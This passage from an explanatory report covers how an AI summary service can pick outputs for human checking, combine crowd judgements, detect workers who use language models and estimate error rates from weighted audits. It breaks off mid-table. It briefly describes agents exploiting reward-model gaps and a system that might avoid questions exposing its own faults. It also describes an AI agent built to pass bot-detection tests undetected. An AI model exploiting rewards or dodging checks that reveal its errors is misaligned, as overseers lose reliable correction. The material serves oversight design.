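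Hancock and colleagues found that the answers made the chatbot better at picking the right reply from 20 candidates. For a chatbot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation, adding 60,000 corrections and 60,000 replies from users who seemed satisfied raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. For one trained on 131,000 human examples, the same additions raised it only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 replies from seemingly satisfied users. Training the chatbot that had 131,000 human examples on its own apparently successful replies lowered its accuracy to 40.4%.

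### Rules for picking outputs

The simplest query rule asks about the output with the lowest confidence:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \hat p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

When every error costs the same, this gives the same order as expected saving, as long as the system first sets aside the summaries it should withhold. If the aim is to teach a model, researchers often prefer outputs whose verdicts are hardest to predict. They measure this with entropy:

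$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at one bit, when $p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%.

Another rule looks for disagreement among several reward models, each trained on a different sample of the same judgements. If model $k$ gives output $y$ the score $r_k(x,y)$, and $\bar r(x,y)$ is the average over $K$ models, the rule picks the outputs with the largest variance:

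$$V(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\bigr)^2$$

Disagreement between models can distinguish a gap in their training from a question on which people are divided. If every model gives a 50% chance that a worker will prefer summary A to summary B, they all predict a toss-up, and another answer would add little. If half the models give 10% and half give 90%, an answer helps show which half is wrong. But models trained on the same judgements can all give the same wrong score, and selecting outputs by disagreement will then miss the error.

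Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and the agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which three reward models' predictions varied most. To test whether this helped, the researchers also trained agents on randomly chosen pairs. In this comparison, they replaced people's answers with simulated ones based on the true score, using 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

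In some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and thought that a system should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information. Results were also worse when the program collected all its answers at the start of training, because the reward model covered only the early behaviour and the agent later exploited the gaps. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies.

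Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the models' uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question on which model $k$ gives "yes" the probability $p_k$, and the average is $\bar p$, it is

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

When half the models give a probability of 10% and half give 90%, the average is 50%, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. When they all give 50%, the gain is zero. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combined an approximate version of this measure with a Swiss tournament, a format that usually pairs competitors with similar records. When few judgements were available, this method beat all the others tested, including random pairing. However, information gain doesn't include the financial cost of errors, so it can favour a question about an error that would cost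 the service almost nothing.

Conformal methods set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the service wants at most a share $\alpha$ of its faulty summaries to escape checking. It collects $n$ summaries that are known to be faulty, gives each a risk score, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then sets the threshold at the score in position $k$, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

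and asks about every new summary that scores at or above it. With 99 faulty summaries and $\alpha$ = 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new faulty summary is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold.

This works even if the risk scores are badly calibrated, but poor scores push the threshold so low that the system asks about nearly everything, which may exceed the budget. The guarantee also requires new faulty summaries to resemble the old ones, so a model update can invalidate it. The old ones have to come from random checks, because a collection the system picked by its own confidence would lack the errors it tends to miss. At an error rate of 2%, finding 99 faulty summaries takes about 5,000 random checks, or 50 days of the service's whole budget.

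*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists further rules, including expected model change, which selects the question whose answer would change the model most, and density-aware methods, which favour outputs that resemble many others. Density-aware methods would suit the summary service, since a fault that affects a common type of article does more damage than one that affects a rare type.

### When seeing the reward has a price

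An agent that acts repeatedly also has to decide how long to keep asking. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent sees a reward, a number scoring its action, after every step. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, drops that assumption. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward, which subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from its total. The reward counts toward that total even if the agent doesn't see it, just as a bad summary harms readers whether or not anyone checks it.

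In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Over $n$ steps, it tries to minimise its expected regret:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward earned at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent took a penalty to see that reward and 0 if not. The penalty makes the problem much harder. In the worst case, regret over $n$ steps grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when the agent can see rewards without a penalty. Ignoring constants, that is about 464 compared with 100 over 10,000 steps.

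An ideal agent pays whenever the expected value of an observation exceeds its price. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of learning a reward by comparing an agent that knows it with one that doesn't:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\pi_{\text{informed}}) - V(\pi_{\text{ignorant}})\right]$$

where $V$ is the total reward an agent can expect from its plan $\pi$.

As with CrowdSynth's fifth opinion on a galaxy, an agent that looks only one observation ahead can stop observing too early. Krueger and colleagues instead have the agent estimate how many observations it would take to change which option looks best, and observe only if their total cost is small enough compared with the expected loss from settling on an option now. In simulations of 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better across different observation costs.

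An agent also shouldn't ask about something it can't avoid. In one test, the first several steps were the same whatever the agent did, and it had a choice only at the end of the route. Agents that estimated the value of information didn't ask about the unavoidable steps and did better. On a simple chain of states they asked too often and did worse, and when the penalty for asking was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues presented these small experiments as preliminary. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) addressed the problem of looking further ahead by using a search method that samples possible futures.

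With a fixed set of options, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that chooses not to ask has the same information at the next step and less time to use it, so it has no more reason to ask then. A news service can't follow that plan, because its articles and its model keep changing. Krueger and colleagues also assume that answers arrive at once and concern only the current action, whereas the service waits hours for answers and can ask about yesterday's summaries.

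In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which it sometimes can't. The agent's environment includes a "monitor" that shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. The monitor has its own states and penalties, which the agent can influence. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a button that turns on monitoring, for which the agent is penalized. The monitor could also be a human expert, whose location affects whether the agent can ask.

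Some rewards may never be visible. If Kazemipour and colleagues' agent still hasn't seen a reward after enough attempts, it assumes the worst about it. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The agent can never see what the third path yields, so it takes the gold. A second procedure makes the agent look for rewards that are merely hard to see, so that it doesn't wrongly avoid them. Agents learned faster with this method than with an earlier one on more than four dozen benchmarks, all far simpler than writing summaries.

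This kind of pessimism would help with overconfidence. If the service can't find anyone qualified to judge its summaries of foreign court rulings, a pessimistic system withholds the summaries that an overconfident one would publish. Unlike the monitor's answers, however, workers' answers can be wrong.

### When people decline to answer

Most query rules assume that a question will get an answer. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, tested what happens when people can ignore the question. Over eight months, their agent posted questions such as "What material is the counter?" under strangers' photographs on Instagram, and used the replies to train a model that answers questions about images. The agent asked about the photographs rather than its own outputs, but volunteers who are asked to judge a system's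 outputs can also choose not to answer.

The agent learned to choose questions that scored well on a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{knowledge}}$$

The knowledge reward was the image model's uncertainty, as in ordinary active learning, where a model chooses its own training questions. The interaction reward was the predicted chance of getting an informative reply, which the agent learned to estimate from earlier successes and failures. Krishna and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that used only one of the rewards, and with a baseline that used both but composed its questions word by word from the whole vocabulary. They measured accuracy on 50,104 separate test questions.

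| Agent | Informative replies by the end | Effect on the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33%, up from 22% | 39.4% accuracy after 236,000 questions and about 70,000 replies |
| Knowledge reward only | 12.3% | 31.4% accuracy after 274,893 questions and about 30,000 replies |
| Interaction reward only | Highest of the four | No useful improvement |
| Word-by-word baseline | 6%, when the researchers stopped it | No useful improvement |

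The full agent led the knowledge-only agent by eight percentage points, a relative gain of 25.6%. The knowledge-only agent drifted towards long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people, and users stopped replying. With only the interaction reward, the agent kept asking about colours and the time of day. People readily answered, but the model learned little from the answers. When human editors reworded the agent's questions, the reply rate was 37%, so the full agent was already close to human performance with the same questions.

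With more than 200,000 questions per agent, this gap in replies is too large to be sampling noise, but each design was deployed only once, so it's unclear how much another run would differ. Mechanical Turk workers vetted every question before it went out, and each question began with a statement that it came from a computer science research project.

The summary service should multiply the value of a question by the chance of getting a usable answer. However, the full agent also asked fewer counting and "why" questions as it learned what people would answer. The service could similarly start to favour short, simple articles, or even avoid questions that would expose its faults. Since it pays its workers, it can offer more for difficult articles instead of avoiding them.

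### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent research on query rules concerns training, where each judgement is meant to improve a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem, where each comparison should improve the reward model's accuracy as much as possible for the money. It cautions that many methods rely on simplified local approximations of the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations has not been fully studied. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a rule with a guarantee on how many judgements it needs, based on the difficulty of the particular problem and not only on the worst case.

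Results differ on how much selection helps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then chose two answers to compare. Their system estimated a score for each answer, with a margin of error. One selection rule chose the pair in which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other, comparing the top of its range with the bottom of the other's. Models trained on the chosen pairs matched or outperformed models trained on data from standard methods, with as few as one-sixth as many judgements.

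In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit from selecting which outputs to compare rather than choosing them at random. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and drew the candidate answers from the model as it trained. Their rule chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap in quality. Models trained on these pairs won no more comparisons than models trained on random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

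The difference may arise because thirty models produce answers of widely varying quality, which gives a rule more to choose from than when every answer comes from one model. The summary service is closer to the single-model case. In both experiments, other AI models supplied the judgements, and Oh and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to human workers or to the largest models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used both human and AI labels to train classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. None of the four selection rules it tested reliably beat random choice.

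Given these results, the service has little reason to use an elaborate rule for collecting training data. But even a rough risk score could be well worth having for catching errors before publication. A random 100 summaries contain about two serious errors, whereas the 100 riskiest would contain 20 if their error rate were 20%.

An agent could also decide for itself when to ask, without a separate score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this on software and database tasks in which the agent can use a tool to ask a person questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, while GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.5. Across both kinds of task, about 40% of Claude's questions were relevant, and they covered about half of what it needed to ask. Even with three attempts, it solved only 24% of the tasks.

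Newer models have replaced these, and asking for missing information differs from asking whether a finished summary is right. But the numbers are low enough that the service would do better to choose summaries by a fixed rule, using a risk score that it regularly checks against random samples.

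## Turning several answers into one judgement

Suppose three workers read the Millbrook summary, which wrongly attributes a baker's warning to the councillor who proposed the parking charge. One worker reports a serious error, and the other two choose "no error". The program has to combine these answers into one verdict, and the best method depends on why two workers missed the mistake.

One worker may have carelessly clicked through without reading, and the other may have misunderstood the task and thought it was to find spelling mistakes. A worker can also read attentively but lack the competence to keep track of who is speaking. On other summaries, careful and able readers will disagree because the question has no single right answer, for example whether a 50-word summary should have included the baker at all.

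Careless mistakes are fairly random, so collecting more answers reduces their effect. A misunderstanding recurs until the requester rewords the question, and if workers lack the skill for the task, the requester needs different workers. A program loses information if it treats an honest difference of opinion as a mistake and corrects it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) adds that the text itself can be ambiguous, so that good workers disagree even when the question is clear.

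### What repetition buys

If each worker is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

A majority of three workers is right when all three are right or exactly two are. When each worker is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. Voting only helps if workers are right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

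Majority voting helps much less when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose one summary in ten misleads every worker, and workers are right about 89% of the time on the rest. Each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, but adding workers can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

| Workers per summary | Independent mistakes | One summary in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
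| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 90% |

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, 475 people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about 5.5 ratings was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time, so voting produced well under half of that gain.

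Some items are hard for everyone. Workers also share biases, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) reviews. In one experiment it describes, the image a worker had just labelled influenced their label for the next one. If every worker sees the summaries in the same order, this influence can bias all their judgements in the same direction, so the program should shuffle the order for each worker.

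### Check questions

A requester can measure a worker's accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers. The scores also help show why answers are bad. On yes-or-no questions, a worker who guesses will be right about half the time, whereas one who is nearly always wrong has probably misread the instructions. Kashima and colleagues give the example of workers who were told to tick normal mail but ticked junk mail. Once the program detects this, it can reverse their answers and use them.

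Many of the summary service's check questions should contain errors. Only 2% of its summaries contain serious errors, so a worker who always chooses "no error" without reading will be right about 98% of the time. The service can create more errors by altering sound summaries, for instance by swapping two speakers. A trusted person should confirm the answers, because if the system used its own judgements as the known answers, it would mark down workers who noticed errors it had missed.

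*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, used strict checks for its image labels. Workers had to score at least 85% on an exam before starting. Each later task had a 10% chance of being a check question, and the requester blocked workers who got one wrong. Workers who answered in under a second got a 14-day block.

Blocking people for a single wrong answer makes sense when the questions are easy. On harder questions, a worker who is right 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right, so the service would lose most of its good workers. If it required seven right out of ten, it would keep 88% of them, but 17% of the people who guess on yes-or-no questions would also pass. Requiring 14 out of 20 would keep 91% of the good workers and let through 6% of the guessers, but each worker would have to answer ten more questions.

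The program can then give more weight to accurate workers. If workers err independently, and the output is as likely to contain an error as not before anyone answers, the best weight for a worker with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.94 for a worker who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so one 95% worker outweighs three 70% workers.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

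A new worker has no record on check questions, and writing enough of them is expensive. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for combining several doctors' diagnoses without already knowing the right answers. As Kashima and colleagues explain, it alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how accurate each person is. The invented table below has five workers and six summaries.

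| Summary | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error | Error | Error | Fine | Error | Error |
| 2 | Error | Error | Fine | Error | Error | Error |
| 3 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Error | Fine | Fine |
| 4 | Fine | Fine | Error | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| 5 | Error | Error | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| 6 | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Error | Fine |

In a simplified version of the method, the program starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct. On that basis, Ana, Ben and Eve are each right five times out of six, and Cleo and Dan four times out of six.

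The program then uses those scores to reassess each summary. A worker who got five out of six right has odds of 5 to 1 of being correct, and a worker who got four right has odds of 2 to 1. On summary 5, Ana and Ben contribute 5 × 5 = 25 in favour of an error, while Cleo, Dan and Eve contribute 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 against. The odds of an error are therefore 25 to 20, a 56% chance, which reverses the majority's verdict.

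The program then rescores the workers using these probabilities. Ana and Ben rise to 91%, Eve falls to 74%, and Cleo and Dan fall to 57%. With the new scores, the chance that summary 5 contains an error rises to 96%, and after one more round it exceeds 99.9%. The program eventually rates Ana and Ben as always right, Eve as right two-thirds of the time, and Cleo and Dan as guessing.

Thirty answers can't justify that much certainty. The program is built on the assumption that workers err independently, so it counts agreement between Ana and Ben as evidence that both are accurate. It would produce the same result if Ben had copied every answer from Ana. Kashima and colleagues describe later versions that allow for correlations between workers, and others that allow for some tasks being harder than others.

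The full method estimates how often each worker catches real errors, how often each worker passes sound summaries, and what share of the summaries are faulty. The service needs those extra estimates because its workers probably miss errors more often than they report errors that aren't there. However, the estimates require far more data than this table contains.

### Combining comparisons

When workers compare two summaries, they don't give either one a score. The Bradley-Terry model works out scores from the results. It assigns each item a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

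$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Taking the logarithm of each strength gives the formula that reward models use.

Suppose the service is testing three sets of instructions, X, Y and Z. Workers prefer X's summaries to Y's in 80 of 100 comparisons, and Y's to Z's in 80 of 100. X is then four times as strong as Y, and Y is four times as strong as Z, so X is 16 times as strong as Z. The model predicts that X will beat Z in 94% of comparisons, although nobody has compared the two. When there are results for all three pairs, the strengths may not fit every result exactly, so the program finds the strengths that make the results most probable.

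If workers preferred X to Z only 60% of the time, a single scale would describe their preferences poorly. They might be judging accuracy in one comparison and readability in another. Workers also differ in skill, and Kashima and colleagues describe an extension that estimates each worker's reliability along with the ranking.

### AutoMan and knowing when to stop

Asking the same number of people about every summary wastes money on the easy ones. If the first two of three workers agree, the third can't change the majority. When each worker is right 80% of the time, the first two agree 68% of the time, so a program that asks the third only when they disagree buys 2.32 answers per summary on average. The service's 300 daily answers would then cover about 129 summaries instead of 100, although some verdicts would take longer because the third worker starts later.

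AutoMan makes this decision automatically. Like TurKit, it puts a program's questions to Mechanical Turk (Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues, *Automan*, 2016). The programmer sets a budget and a confidence level, 95% by default. The runtime, the software that manages the program while it runs, then schedules, prices and repeats the tasks.

AutoMan starts by assuming that everyone will agree, and calculates how many matching answers it needs to rule out guessing. If $n$ workers choose at random among $k$ options, the chance that they all pick the same one is $k(1/k)^n$, so the confidence in a unanimous answer is

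$$1 - k\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

The Millbrook question has four options. Three matching answers give 93.75% confidence, just short of the target, and four give 98.4%, so AutoMan would ask four people. A yes-or-no question would need six matching answers. If the answer is a seven-digit number, two matching answers are enough.

If the workers disagree, AutoMan estimates how many more answers it needs, buys them and tests again. With 25 answers to a four-option question, 12 matching ones, less than a majority, are enough for 95% confidence in a single test. But each new test gives guesses another chance to agree by luck, so AutoMan sets a stricter standard when it tests repeatedly. It also prevents anyone from answering the same question twice.

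When nobody accepts a task, AutoMan increases both the pay and the time allowed. If the pay rose too fast, workers would do better to wait. For example, if a task has a 50% chance of still being available in the next round, AutoMan can at most double the pay, because doubling it makes waiting worth exactly as much as accepting now. If the budget runs out, AutoMan pauses and lets the programmer add money or accept a less certain answer.

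Barowy and colleagues ran AutoMan twice on 72 photographs of licence plates that were extremely difficult to read. It got 91.6% of the plates right, at about 12 cents each.

AutoMan's confidence level measures how unlikely it is that the workers were guessing, not how likely they are to be right. Barowy and colleagues assume that workers act independently and do at least as well as chance. Lazy workers on the summary task would probably choose "no error" every time, and four of them would give AutoMan 98.4% confidence in a faulty summary. AutoMan also doesn't pay for answers it marks as incorrect, so the worker who noticed the baker's quotation could go unpaid.

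A program can judge factual errors better by weighing the evidence as well as the votes. The worker who reported the Millbrook error also copied out the words that show it. The program can send those words to another worker and ask who said them, which is much easier to answer than whether the whole summary is right.

### When disagreement is information

In one test of AutoMan, workers counted the spoiled apples in a picture. They split almost evenly between two answers because they disagreed about what counts as spoiled. AutoMan kept buying answers until one side was far enough ahead. Barowy and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, but the money would have been better spent on a clearer question.

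Sometimes a clearer question doesn't resolve disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone couldn't explain it.

A majority vote can exclude the people whose view is most relevant. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) discusses research on offensive statements, which argues that the majority may be systematically wrong when few raters belong to the group a statement targets. If 10% of workers belong to that group, they will be the majority on fewer than 3% of randomly chosen panels of three. They are even less likely to be the majority on a larger panel, so buying more answers would make the problem worse.

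Averaging has a similar problem, because it can produce a rating that no one gave. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. One scale measured how clearly the answer conveyed the AI's limits. On this scale, the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the most lenient one gave a 4. Averaging those two ratings gives a 3. In interviews, the strictest psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. For the most lenient one, it was enough that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

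Across all the scales, only about 27% of the variation in single ratings reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. That share falls when the answers are similar in quality, so it can make raters look further apart than they are. The researchers also picked psychiatrists with different specialities and outlooks, which made disagreement more likely. But the gap between raters on the AI's limits was large and consistent, and the interviews explained it. Adding more psychiatrists would give a more precise average but wouldn't settle which standard to apply.

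The judgement can therefore depend on who answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that different pools of raters disagree a great deal about individual items, and that this can go unnoticed when researchers only use the ratings to rank a few systems. In the summary service, two groups of workers could favour the same set of instructions overall while disagreeing about many of the summaries.

The service should keep every individual answer, along with the share of workers who chose each option. "70% found the summary clear" is more useful than "the summary is clear". Combining comparisons loses this detail. If 60% of workers strongly prefer short summaries and 40% strongly prefer detailed ones, the Bradley-Terry model gives the short ones a slight lead, just as it would if everyone found the choice difficult. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that training on combined labels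 rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not people agreed, and recommends publishing the individual preferences.

A language model can't reliably fill in the range of opinion missing from the collected answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that training models to reason, using problems with checkable answers, made them considerably worse at predicting disagreement on the items where people disagreed most.

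### When workers ask a language model

All these methods assume that people are answering the questions. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) warned in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that researchers could no longer take this for granted. Researchers use human answers to check language models, but workers can earn money faster by getting the answers from those models.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), had 161 workers on the platform Prolific summarise scientific abstracts. A classifier trained on older human summaries and AI-generated ones attributed about a third of the new summaries to language models. The classifier had no data on pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted text and only 9% of the others, which makes the estimate more credible. The share may be lower for short judgements,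 because summarising is an especially tempting task to hand to a model.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text, 44 reported seeing answers written by language models. This is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, not the share of answers affected. It may be too high, because people worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, or too low, because some researchers may have missed it. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey.

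When workers use language models to answer, an AI system that wants a human check gets a model's judgement instead. A worker pastes the Millbrook article and summary into a model, which may be the one that wrote the summary or one trained in much the same way. If the model misses the misattributed quotation, the worker reports "no error", and the system counts the model's mistake as human approval. Suppose a third of workers rely on a model that misses the error, and the rest are right 80% of the time. A majority of three will then be right only 55% of the time on that kind of error, compared with 89.6% if nobody used a model.

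Quality control can make the problem worse. Workers who use the same model will agree with one another, so AutoMan would stop early and the Dawid-Skene method would rate them as highly accurate. They may also do well on check questions, particularly if these contain errors that the model can easily detect.

Some workers may be using AI agents to answer instead of reading the task themselves. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests designed to distinguish people from AI agents that fill in surveys. They also gave the tests to 211 people in person and found that many people failed several of the tests, so they kept the five that worked best. At least one of these five was failed by 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% of those on Mechanical Turk, who were recruited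 through CloudResearch. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so a new service would have to use another platform.

Typing patterns were the most effective test, but they can't be used on a worker who only ticks a box. Flagging workers who copy text from the Millbrook page wouldn't help either, because the task tells them to copy the words that show the mistake. Having them click on the words instead would make copying a more useful warning sign.

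Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and the tests never detected it. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. That cost will deter cheating less as models get cheaper. The tests also may not catch people who get help from a model but enter the answers themselves, which is the more likely problem for the summary service.

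Requesters can discourage workers from using models but can't prevent it. In a second experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention*, asking workers directly not to use language models and showing them the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Disabling copy and paste also helped, but it removed one of the best signs of AI use. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) combined a ban on AI with attention checks, blocks on known browser agents and flags for copied text, and still acknowledged that no set of measures could rule out AI use. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks were meant to catch inattentive people, and language models can easily follow the instructions in them.

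*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice answers, where there is no writing style to examine. The requester has a language model answer the same questions, then tests whether workers agree with one another more than the model's answers would explain. For example, if the model passes 100 summaries and two workers report errors in the same five, they have probably noticed something the model missed. Workers who only copy the model would show no extra agreement. The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced data, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how workers cheat. Two workers who both copy a model the requester didn't use could still look like independent readers.

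### What a crowd cannot judge

Even real people who do their own work can't judge everything. VentureBeat reports that Rapidata reaches people through apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, where users can spend a few seconds answering a question instead of watching an advertisement. Rapidata says it builds profiles of users' reliability and expertise. These users could judge which of two short summaries is more readable, but a few seconds isn't enough to check either one against a long article.

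More time doesn't help if the worker lacks the knowledge. Suppose a summary of a court ruling says that an appeal succeeded, when the court only sent the case back for a new hearing. Most workers might miss the difference, in which case asking more workers would make the wrong verdict more likely. A lawyer could settle the question. Jafari and colleagues' results suggest that experts are much less likely to settle questions of professional judgement, such as how direct an AI should be with someone in distress. The service should therefore ask experts narrow factual questions where it can, and report their disagreements on other questions.

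AI can also help ordinary workers. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searched the web, quoted sources and rated 1,918 sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. The model rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones could be a little smaller.

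They then tested different ways of showing raters the model's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the model's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Also showing the reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy, because raters followed the model when it was wrong. In a further round, majority verdicts from raters who saw only the evidence raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

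Practice probably accounts for part of that last gain, since many of the raters came from the same pool as before. In a later round, raters without help brought the combined system to 90.3%. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters without help.

For the summary service, these results favour highlighting the passages relevant to each claim, and they are another reason to keep the model's verdict hidden. The service would also need to keep giving some workers the article without highlights, so that it could tell when the highlighting had stopped helping.

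## Estimating an error rate from human judgements

A query rule that is good at catching errors sends workers the summaries most likely to be bad. The workers' judgements therefore overstate the error rate of the whole output unless the system corrects for how it picked those summaries.

Suppose the service pays for a larger audit than usual of one day's output. The system uses its own confidence scores to divide the day's 10,000 summaries into 1,000 low-confidence and 9,000 high-confidence ones. It draws 200 at random from each group, and one worker judges each sampled summary. Workers flag serious errors in 40 of the 200 low-confidence summaries and two of the 200 high-confidence ones.

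| Group | Summaries | Judged | Flagged | Each judged summary represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 5 summaries | 200 |
| High confidence | 9,000 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 45 summaries | 90 |

Pooling the judgements gives 42 flags out of 400, or 10.5%. That is far too high, because half of the judged summaries came from a group that makes up only a tenth of the output. Weighting each group by its size gives 290 errors in 10,000 summaries, or 2.9%.

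### Weighting an audit sample

The same calculation works for any audit sample, meaning outputs drawn at random with known probabilities. If the system picks summary $i$ out of $N$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a flagged summary and 0 for any other, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{judged}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is 1/5 for a low-confidence summary and 1/45 for a high-confidence one. Every summary must have some chance of selection. If a query rule sends workers every summary below a confidence threshold and none above it, their judgements provide no information about the summaries above it, and weighting can't correct for this. This is why the Millbrook request stored the query rule's probability of picking the summary.

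A sample of 400 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the output, and workers flag a share $p_g$ of the $n_g$ summaries they judge from it, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}}$$

In this audit the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the flag rate for the whole day could plausibly be from 1.5% to 4.3%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the high-confidence group, where one more flag would raise the estimate by 0.45 points. The formula is also unreliable when there are so few flags. An exact calculation for the high-confidence group alone gives a range of about 0.1% to 3.6%, or 11 to 320 summaries.

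The table below compares four ways to spend 400 judgements, assuming that the flag rates in the two groups really are 20% and 1%.

| Summaries judged | Errors found | Margin for the whole output |
|---|---|---|
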